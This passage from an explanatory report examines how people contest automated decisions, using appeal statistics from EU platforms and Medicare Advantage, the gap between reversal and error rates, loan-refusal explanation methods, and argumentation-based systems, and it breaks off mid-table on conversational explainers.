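European data protection authorities have long held that a human check must be more than symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the ICO's more concrete draft, the reviewer should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence the affected person sends, and understand the system's limits. The organisation should record how the reviewer reached the result. Spot checks do not count, because the affected person cannot start one.

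New evidence probably matters most. In the example of the closed bridge, a reviewer who has only the software's map of the driver's route will see the same detour and agree with the software, however conscientious and senior the reviewer is. A second reviewer with the same map will agree too, so Uber's rule that two employees had to be unanimous was a weak safeguard against this kind of mistake unless one of them spoke to the driver. The rule could still catch errors visible in the file, such as trips by someone else recorded under the driver's name.

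There is little evidence about how often reviewers change platforms' decisions about workers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. If this is roughly typical, platforms often deactivate people who have done nothing wrong, and some process corrects the mistake for many of them. But the data are self-reported and come from one American state. Simet and Bacciarelli do not report how many of those who weren't cleared had challenged the decision, or whether those who were cleared had spoken to anyone.

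The ICO wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. This is good advice, but the figure is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two platforms each overturn 5% of the deactivations that drivers challenge. The first may have accurate software, while the second may have reviewers who approve nearly everything. A regulator could have independent reviewers talk to 100 drivers from each platform whose challenges failed, and decide their cases afresh. If they disagreed with the first platform in 2 cases and with the second in 30, the second platform's review would be close to a rubber stamp.

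## Who appeals and who wins: content moderation and health insurance

Ride-hailing companies publish little about how often they reinstate drivers, but online platforms in the EU and private insurers in the American Medicare programme must report the outcomes of appeals. Together, the platforms and insurers have handled well over 100 million appeals. Most people in both systems never appeal, but those who do often win.

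### Reasons by the billion

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the rule applied and why the content falls under it, and how to challenge the decision (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but the Act sets no benchmark for this (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*).

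Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which lists about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, but that figure depends on how accurately they report. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports while declaring none in the database. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in late 2023 and early 2024, and found that automated systems enforced the vast majority of decisions.

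Many statements explain very little. The most common violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues cite research in which nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. They think the form may be partly responsible, because a platform that bans nudity in its terms can accurately file a nude photo under either a specific category or the general one. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024), which analysed 131 million statements, had already found that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

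Brandes looked at 25 statements from 25 platforms. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A better statement listed two permissions that a developer's browser extension had requested but did not use, which the developer could check and fix. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

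The public copies may also be less informative than what users receive. For example, they leave out how to appeal, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* considers relevant only to the recipient. But users do not seem much happier with their own versions. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, the German regulator received 2,033 complaints in 2025 about possible breaches of the DSA, mainly over poorly justified account suspensions and opaque removals.

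### Appealing to the platform, then to an outside body

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them.

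*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tabulation of very large platforms' official reports, shows that platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and wholly or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate was 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

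YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, receive more hopeless complaints, or review complaints less generously. The reports don't show which, and they may not be comparable, since *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that all eight platforms it examined failed to follow some of the reporting instructions.

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith. Users filed 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

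Most of these rulings were probably defaults, so the result is less damaging to the platforms than it looks. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes how defaults happen at one of the bodies, based in Dublin. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without examining the case.

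The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, 7,378 of them (72%) by default. In the other 2,907, where it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including defaults, users won 88% of all decisions.

Most of the cases the Centre reviewed concerned posts that people wanted platforms to take down. Users appealing decisions about their own posts or accounts succeeded less often. The Centre overturned 52% of the removals and 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed.

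The 35% figure for suspensions comes from fewer than 150 cases, although the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 disputes. If platforms send the content mainly when they expect to win, 35% is too low an estimate of how many suspensions were wrong. Platforms sometimes tell the Centre that they cannot find the content, so they may not be withholding it deliberately, but nobody outside the companies can check.

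Some users get a platform's decision changed. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the photo complied with Meta's rule on blurring nipples. The Centre agreed, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. But many successful complaints have no effect. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups about posts that platforms had left up. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

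The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. The Commission is now evaluating the DSA, including both kinds of appeal, and aims to finish in November 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

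### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In 2024, 33 million people received it through private insurers under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, which means they must approve the service before they will cover it.

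The latest figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) wholly or partly. A partial refusal might mean approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

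Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, insurers reconsidered 115 on appeal and reversed about 93. Nobody appealed against the other 885.

KFF cautions that a reversal does not always mean the insurer misjudged the request. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal. The first refusal may then have been reasonable given the documents the insurer had, but the patient still waited for treatment. A message such as "We need the scan from 3 May" might have prevented both the refusal and the appeal.

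The insurers' success rates on appeal differ widely. At Kaiser, people appealed against 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of their appeals, while at Centene people won 95.5% of theirs. Government-run Medicare uses prior authorisation for far fewer services, and people won only 28.7% of first-level appeals there in 2022.

KFF's figures do not show how many refusals software made or recommended. The best-known allegations about such software concern nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used the program to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and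 breach of the duty of good faith to proceed and dismissed the others. The judge did not decide how UnitedHealth had used the program.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The Lokken plaintiffs put nH Predict's error rate at 90%, because people who appealed won about that often. They also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* makes a similar inference more cautiously, calling the platforms' reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". Both inferences assume that the decisions people appeal resemble the ones they don't.

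Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so suppose 40% of those wrongly refused appeal, compared with 5% of the other 900. The insurer then receives 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If its reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 40 of the 85 decisions, or 47%, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong. The other 60 wrong refusals stand because nobody appealed them.

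The next table changes how many people appeal and keeps the 100 errors and the perfect reviewers.

| Appeal process | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Others who appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 5% | 85 | 40 (47%) | 60 |
| Hard to use | 10% | 1% | 19 | 10 (53%) | 90 |
| Easy to use | 80% | 20% | 260 | 80 (31%) | 20 |
| Easy to use, with clear reasons | 80% | 5% | 125 | 80 (64%) | 20 |

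The hard-to-use process has a higher reversal rate than the original but leaves 50% more errors uncorrected. Making appeals easy for everyone lowers the reversal rate to 31% but corrects twice as many errors as before. A regulator that judged quality by reversal rate would rank these processes in the wrong order.

The last row assumes that people who learn the true reason for a correct refusal can see that they would lose an appeal, and so don't file one. The insurer then corrects the same number of errors with about half as many reviews. This would be a strong practical argument for specific explanations, but the numbers are invented, and some people will appeal even when the reasons are clear.

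The actual Medicare Advantage figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 9% to 98%. People won appeals against about 9% of all refusals, so the error rate was about 9% if every unappealed refusal was right and 98% if they were all wrong. Even this range assumes that every reversal corrected an error, which KFF's point about missing documents makes doubtful.

### People who do not appeal

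Some people don't appeal because the refusal was right, and others because the process is too much trouble or they have never heard of it. Only the second group is a problem, and it seems to be large. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of those appealed. The reversal rate should have fallen noticeably if the additional appeals had been much weaker. This suggests many people with good cases had not been appealing, and probably still aren't, though the kinds of treatment insurers refused may also have changed.

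One likely reason people don't appeal is that they don't know how, or don't know that they can. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a company blog post, cites an earlier KFF survey in which many people did not know how to file an appeal. In Europe, Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that most people did not know the outside dispute bodies existed when they opened in 2024. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which had its busiest day for disputes from individuals when it published its report in May 2026. In July 2025, its network of dispute bodies had asked TikTok to tell users about the bodies more clearly. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer when the Centre asked about them in December.

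Organised groups are better at using the system. The three campaign groups accounted for more than a third of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content. Their disputes may well have been justified, and they exposed hate speech that platforms had missed. But the Centre's results partly reflect what a few persistent organisations chose to send it.

Delay must discourage people too. The Centre takes 65 days on average, which is a long time for somebody who earns a living through a suspended account. KFF warns that delays may harm patients' health. Someone who needs care this week may pay for it privately or go without, and a later reversal will not undo that.

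Platforms can also suspend users who repeatedly make manifestly unfounded complaints. They did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of those suspensions. This may keep out spam, but a user who has received only a vague reason for a moderation decision can't easily tell whether a complaint about it is unfounded.

All eleven dispute bodies in Europe are free for users, so cost is not an obstacle to using them. The platform pays whatever the outcome. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards the bodies for handling many disputes rather than deciding them well. They work with a group of platforms, which have an interest in paying less, but they also cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. Participants played a game modelled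 on content moderation, in which an outside body could overrule the platform. Having the outside body made the platform's decisions more accurate when complainants paid a significant fee and got it back if they won.

A refundable fee discourages people who expect to lose, which works well if they know whether they have a good case. When a platform removes a post for an "other violation", the user does not know, and may give up a justified appeal to avoid risking €10. The fee would also be harder on poorer users. It seems better to improve the explanations first and then see whether unjustified appeals are still a serious burden.

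The public Medicare figures do not show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less. Insurers report totals for each contract, which usually combines several plans. A 2024 rule would have required them to analyse how prior authorisation affects people with certain social risk factors, but the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

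Organisations could respond to Edwards and Veale's objection that individual rights mainly help people with time and expertise by reviewing some decisions without waiting for an appeal. Here is what different methods would achieve in the original example, again assuming perfect reviewers.

| Method | Reviews | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 85 | 40 |
| Random sample of 100 refusals | 100 | About 10 |
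| Appeals, plus 100 of the refusals nobody appealed | 185 | About 47 |
| Automatic review of every refusal | 1,000 | 100 |

Appeals are the cheapest way to find errors, because the people affected have already filtered out some of the correct decisions. Reviewing every decision automatically finds all the errors but takes many more reviews. Medicare Advantage insurers would have had to review about 4.1 million refusals in 2024 instead of about 470,000. That would be expensive, though perhaps worth it for the decisions that do the most damage, such as ending a frail patient's nursing care. Human review of every case is impossible for billions of moderation decisions.

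Reviewing a random sample of refusals would correct few errors, but it would show roughly how many unappealed refusals were wrong, which appeals cannot. About 3.6 million refusals went unappealed in 2024. If independent reviewers examined a random 1,000 of them, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. That would be far more precise than a range of 9% to 98%, and it would cost very little.

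If a scan is missing from the file, however, the reviewers would need to contact the patient or doctor. Automatic review therefore can't replace contestation when the decisive evidence is outside the file. It works better when the organisation had complete information but misapplied its own rule.

Organisations could also use successful appeals to find similar mistakes. When Meta restored the Czech photographer's picture, it could have searched for other photos that it had removed despite the same kind of blurring. Nothing in the Centre's account suggests that Meta did.

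KFF mentions bills in Congress that would penalise insurers if they reverse too many refusals on appeal. Insurers could avoid the penalty by making better initial decisions, but also by rejecting justified appeals. A penalty based on an independent random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, would give insurers a reason to correct their mistakes without penalising reversals.

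## A refused loan worked through: what gives grounds to overturn it

Reviewers who re-examine a refusal, whether after an appeal or in a random sample, need to know what would justify reversing it. The woman refused a loan because of a stranger's phone bill is a test case. She scored 580 points when the lender required 600, and she would have scored 620 without the bill. Almost anyone would agree that she deserves a new decision, but it is hard to say what proves it, and the explanations that lenders can generate most easily do not prove it.

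### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) begins by distinguishing recourse from contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she was a poor risk, while one who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid the loan in her circumstances at the time.

A refusal can be wrong about the person, if she would have repaid, or wrong given the data, if people with her true data repay often enough to meet the lender's own standard. A lender with threshold *t* should approve someone with true data *x* if *p(x)* > *t*, where *p(x)* is the true chance that a person with that data repays. The lender has only a model's estimate of *p* and the file's record of *x*, and either may be wrong.

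A refusal can involve one kind of error without the other. Suppose the lender wants more than a 90% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have an 85% chance. It refuses all 100, which is right given the data, but about 85 of them would have repaid, so most of the refusals are wrong about the person. An applicant who protests that she would have repaid is probably correct, but the lender cannot tell which applicants would have.

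The woman whose file includes a stranger's phone bill has a better argument, because the refusal was wrong. The bill should not be in her file, and without it she meets the lender's standard.

This approach holds the lender to its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues choose it because most disputes end in negotiation, not in court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument that follows from its own rules. They deliberately leave out objections to the rules themselves, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates, because other researchers have studied these at length.

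### Why the usual explanations prove so little

Freiesleben and colleagues find that, for three common explanation methods, something odd in an explanation does not establish that the model treated the person wrongly, even if the person is right about what is odd. People often draw that conclusion anyway.

One of their examples uses real data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The decision tree they trained refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly turn a bad risk into a good one, so this counterfactual shows that the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests, possibly the one it would have approved.

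In the same case, LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's results for similar applications, gave the amount requested a positive weight, as though borrowing more made repayment more likely. If the formula fits closely enough, this proves that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are wrong. That is an even weaker ground for overturning the refusal, because an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision.

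Anchors are conditions under which a model nearly always reaches the same result for cases like the person's. For example, it might refuse nearly all such applicants who have an unpaid bill and want a loan of more than two years. A refused applicant may know that people with large savings deserve a loan even if they meet these conditions. If enough people with large savings meet them, the model must be refusing some of those people wrongly, but this doesn't show that she was wrongly refused.

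The German tree was a poor model. It classified 68% of the test applicants correctly, less than the 70% that approving everyone would have achieved. A competent lender's model would probably produce fewer results this strange. But the logical gap does not depend on the model's quality, as Freiesleben and colleagues show with an artificial lender.

Each of this lender's applicants has a single characteristic, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve everyone with more than a 50% chance, but its model estimates the chance as 2*x* for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for the rest. Two applicants count as similar if their values of *x* are close enough.

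| *x* | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. She objects that the difference is trivial and that the lender should treat both applicants alike. She is right, but treating them alike means refusing both. Her complaint exposes a real mistake, which happens to be in somebody else's favour. (Freiesleben and colleagues put the second applicant at 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 50% and the model would still refuse.)

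The same goes for the statement that the woman would have got her loan without the phone bill. The lender might have been right to count the bill if it were hers, so the statement is a ground for reversal only if she also proves that the bill is not hers.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Incorrect data is the clearest of the three stronger kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. The woman has to show that the bill belongs to someone else, and the lender has to rerun the model without it. Like Stewart, Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants rerun the model with altered inputs, but their version, "what-if access", covers a limited number of inputs that the applicant chooses. If the corrected data produces an approval, the lender has to either accept it or argue that the model is unreliable, which would also undermine the original refusal.

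What-if access would also spare people pointless disputes. Suppose the bill was hers, but her income was average and the file understated it. The model gives 590 points to an applicant with an average income and an unpaid bill, so correcting the error would not have got her the loan. She could find this out in a minute instead of collecting payslips for a month.

Sometimes the data is right but leaves out something important. Suppose the woman had refused to pay her own phone bill because the operator kept charging her after she had cancelled the contract. The unpaid bill on her record is accurate, but the model has no input for why she didn't pay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if adding it to the data would change the correct decision. They give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and a version history.

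Rerunning the model can't show how much such a fact should matter, because the model has no input for it. The woman has to explain why a quarrel with a phone operator is weak evidence of whether she repays loans, and somebody has to judge her explanation, so a conversation with a competent person is hard to replace here.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that more evidence will not increase the number of people a lender is wrong about, if the lender uses its evidence perfectly. If we count wrong decisions, this seems to hold in general only when the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a lender requires more than a 90% chance, and 100 applicants each have a 92% chance. It approves them all, and about 8 default. A new fact then shows that 50 of them have a 96% chance and the other 50 have an 88% chance. The lender now approves only the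 first group, of whom about 2 default, and refuses the second, of whom about 44 would have repaid. That is about 46 wrong decisions instead of 8. The lender may still prefer this result, because a default costs far more than a lost customer.

There is still a case for hearing refused applicants. If new evidence lifts someone's chance of repaying above 90%, the lender replaces a refusal with an approval that is very likely right. But in practice, applicants will send the facts that help them and leave out the rest, so the lender has to allow for what they omit.

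### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about particular people. This can happen because training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. A lender could repeat the training 100 times with different choices and get 100 such models.

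Suppose the phone bill was the woman's after all, so her file is correct. Of 100 equally good models, 38 would approve her and 62, including the lender's own, would refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller share, 0.38, to estimate the minimum chance of error. Given her data, either approving or refusing her is correct. If approving is correct, the 62 models that refuse are wrong, and if refusing is correct, the 38 that approve are wrong. Either way, at least 38 of the 100 models are wrong about her.

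The split among the models does not show how likely it is that her refusal was wrong, so it does not follow that the chance is at least 38%. That figure is the chance of error for a lender about to pick one of the models at random. This lender has already picked, and its model refused her. Her refusal is wrong if "approve" is the correct decision, but if "refuse" is correct, her refusal is right and all 38 errors are in models the lender did not use.

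Agreement between the models would not show that the refusal was right either. All 100 might refuse her because they were trained on the same biased records, or because her file contains a stranger's bill. The bound would then be zero even though the refusal was wrong. The theorem assumes correct data, so it does not help the woman in the original example.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that disagreement among equally good models can justify a reversal unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model. This is easier to accept when the models split 50 to 50 than when they split 38 to 62, because then the lender can reply that most of them agree with its decision. The split might be better used to decide who gets a careful human review, since they also argue that overlooked facts matter most where the model is uncertain.

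A lender could also easily manipulate the figure by choosing models that happen to agree about an applicant, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw models at random and without regard to her data. It also needs a fair number of models, because small samples understate disagreement. Suppose each model is equally likely to approve or refuse her. The true figure is then 0.5, but if the lender draws only two models, they will agree half the time, so its estimate will average 0.25.

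### Does the GDPR already require this?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person express her point of view, which they read as a right to submit overlooked facts. They think the right to an explanation covers anything that helps her understand the decision, including what-if access and how much equally good models disagree. They also cite Recital 71, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

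The reading is most convincing for data and overlooked facts, because the articles themselves give people the right to see their data and state their view. What-if access goes further than the CJEU did in the case of the €10 phone contract, where the Court suggested that one counterfactual might be enough. Disagreement between models is the hardest ground to fit into this reading, because the Court asked for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a lender that trained one model did not apply the other 99.

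They concede that training extra models would be expensive and that what-if access might expose trade secrets. But they argue that a right to contest means little without usable evidence, and that an organisation that cannot provide any should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require an explanation to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than it would take to overturn the decision. By that standard, an error in a case close to the applicant's can justify a review. The German applicant who would have been approved for a loan by asking for 38 more has not shown that the refusal was wrong, but someone should review it.

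Even so, Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual will help many people, since several are usually true at once and the organisation chooses which to send. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already is. If it mentions another change that would also have worked, she may never discover the mistake. It would be simpler to show her the data and ask whether it is right.

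Discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside, makes it even harder to choose a counterfactual. Advice on how to get a loan next time should mention things the applicant can change, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot, such as her race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who would still have been rejected as a man, or as a white woman, but not as a white man. Checking every combination of ten such characteristics would take 1,023 tests.

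Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the system. Without a limit, someone could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

Suppose the woman can ask five questions. If she has not seen her file, she may well ask about her income, job, address, savings and the size of the loan, and never ask about a bill she does not know exists. Once she has seen the file, she needs only one question, about the bill. Lenders should therefore show people their data before offering them a what-if service, and showing the data is also cheaper.

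Case workers would cost more, as Huang and Grote admit. They would probably be most useful when a fact has been overlooked, because people often do not know which facts matter. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan man will suffer from chronic fatigue, which is plausible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. He can object only if he, or someone helping him, knows enough medicine to make the connection.

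### What legal experts made of the explanations

Lawyers who specialise in this field might get more out of technical explanations than an ordinary applicant would. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on law and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

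The questionnaire described an invented bank whose model refused loans, and the experts answered as the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall. Each also saw two of three explanations of an individual refusal:

- a SHAP chart for that applicant
- a table of counterfactuals, generated by a program called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other a change that would reverse it

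The experts judged these explanations twice, once for an applicant the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for an applicant it had misclassified.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and too incomplete to show whether the decision was lawful. The overall chart did worst, since it contained nothing about the applicant. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would let her contest the refusal, but they were evenly divided on the individual SHAP chart. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please a customer seeking recourse, meaning one who wanted to improve her finances and reapply, but did not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination.

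The answers hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This fits Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, because an account of how a model reached its result can look much the same whether or not the result is right. But it supports the argument only indirectly, since the researchers asked the experts for opinions and did not have them try to pick out the mistaken refusal, which would have been a more direct test.

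State and colleagues rightly advise caution about such a small group, in which only four experts judged the LORE rules. Despite the study's title, nobody could question the explanations, so the study is evidence about static documentation. State and colleagues suggest making explanations layered and more conversational, based on what some of the experts said they would like. Some wanted the bank to justify the decision as well as explain it, and one cared more about an efficient procedure than about whether people understood the rules.

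### A system built to be argued with

Some computer scientists would let people contest a decision within the software used to make it. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) describe software that represents a decision as a network of arguments. A user can add an argument, attack one or change its strength, and the software recalculates the result.

The calculation for the woman's application follows a rule called DF-QuAD, which *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) sets out in full. Every argument has a starting strength *v* between 0 and 1, and other arguments may attack or support it. If the combined attack *a* is stronger than the combined support *s*, the new strength is *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*). If the support is stronger, it is *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*). Several attacks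 on the same argument combine into a single value that cannot exceed 1. For example, attacks of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. Support combines in the same way.

Suppose the lender approves any application in which the claim "grant the loan" ends with a strength above 0.5. The claim starts at 0.5. The missed phone payment attacks it with a strength of 0.8, and the woman's stable income supports it with a strength of 0.6.

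1. The attack exceeds the support by 0.2, so "grant" falls to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the lender refuses.
2. The woman submits a letter in which the phone operator confirms that the bill belongs to someone else. The letter enters the network with a strength of 0.9. It attacks the missed payment, since it says nothing directly about whether she should get a loan.
3. Nothing supports the missed payment, so its strength drops to 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08.
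4. The support for the loan now exceeds the attack by 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52. "Grant" rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.52) = 0.76, and the lender approves.

Anyone with a calculator can check these steps and see that the letter changed the result. The network is also a faithful explanation, because it makes the decision. If the lender kept its old scoring model and used the network only to discuss refusals with applicants, the network would be another post-hoc explanation.

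A drawback of the rule is that it weakens false records but does not remove them. Deleting the bill would have taken "grant" to 0.80 instead of 0.76. This makes no difference to the woman, but an applicant with the same bill and the same letter whose income counted for only 0.05 would end at 0.485 and be refused. Deleting the bill would have given her 0.525. American credit agencies must delete an entry they cannot verify, which seems the better rule.

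### Who sets the weights

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the lender rated the operator's letter at 0.2 instead of 0.9, the missed payment would keep a strength of 0.64, and "grant" would reach only 0.48. She gets the loan only if the letter is rated above 0.25, and DF-QuAD does not determine whether it should be.

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study networks in which each link also has a weight, which multiplies the strength of the argument passing through it. They define contestation as finding link weights that produce a desired result, and wrote a program to do this. In their first experiment, the program succeeded on every network, 100 for each size from 10 to 100 arguments. The networks were random and involved no people or real decisions, and the researchers chose results they knew were attainable.

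In the woman's case, changing the weights of the two links could move "grant" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8 before she submitted any proof. Halving the weight of the missed payment would raise it to 0.6 and get her the loan without any evidence. Adjusting weights this way is harmless for film recommendations, one of the uses Yin and colleagues discuss, because the viewer's own preferences should decide. But a loan applicant shouldn't be allowed to choose how much unpaid bills matter, and a lender that can adjust the weights after seeing her case could justify almost any decision.

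Lenders could avoid some of this by setting the strength of common kinds of evidence in advance. For example, a written confirmation from the company that reported a debt might always count as 1, which would reduce the disputed entry to zero.

In some recent systems, a language model sets the arguments' starting strengths. Dejl and colleagues built one called ArgEval and tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes a network of arguments about each treatment. It also sets every starting strength, except that the main claim starts at 0.5 in half of the versions tested. The network shows exactly how a starting strength of 0.8 affected the result, but not why the language model assigned it.

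The researchers tested the system on 360 short descriptions of invented patients and nine treatments, comparing its recommendations with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best of 16 versions matched 88.2% of the labels, and the worst matched 44.3%. A language model that simply gave its own rating did about as well as the best version, matching 86.3% or 87.8% depending on the model. Letting the language model set the main claim's strength lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, so the starting numbers affect the results in practice as well as in theory.

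Dejl and colleagues then contested the recommendations for a single patient. In a version of middling quality, they adjusted the strengths of arguments about one radiotherapy option and clarified two definitions that had caused the system to miss reasons against surgery. Because all patients share the same networks, these changes raised the match rate across the whole set from 80.1% to 87.8%.

A lender with such a system could apply the correction from one successful complaint to people who never complained. It could spread a mistaken correction just as widely, so it would need to test each change on other cases first. The experiment is also a favourable example, because the researchers picked the case and made the changes themselves, and the patients were all combinations of the same five characteristics. Loan applicants' circumstances vary more, so a correction for one applicant would probably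 carry over less well to others.

Dejl and colleagues leave user studies for later. Vasileiou and colleagues list many questions such studies would have to answer, including whether checking the arguments takes longer than deciding without them, whether people rely on them too much, and when the discussion should end. They also ask how to resolve disagreements, which would matter most to the woman. If she rates the operator's letter at 0.9 and the lender rates it at 0.2, the software will correctly calculate a result for each rating, but somebody with authority over the loan still has to choose between them.

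## Experiments with explanations people can question

Researchers have run user studies on conversational explainers, which are simpler than argument networks and answer questions about a decision without letting the user change anything. People generally find information faster by asking these programs questions than by searching through charts. It is much less clear that they judge decisions better afterwards, and in one experiment they became more likely to follow bad advice.

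### From a question to an answer

A conversational explainer matches the user's question to an explanation method, runs that method on the decision model, and puts the result into words. If the lender offered one to the woman with the stranger's phone bill, the explainer might handle her questions like this.

| Her question | What the program runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Feature attribution | Unpaid bill, minus 45 points; income, minus 15 |
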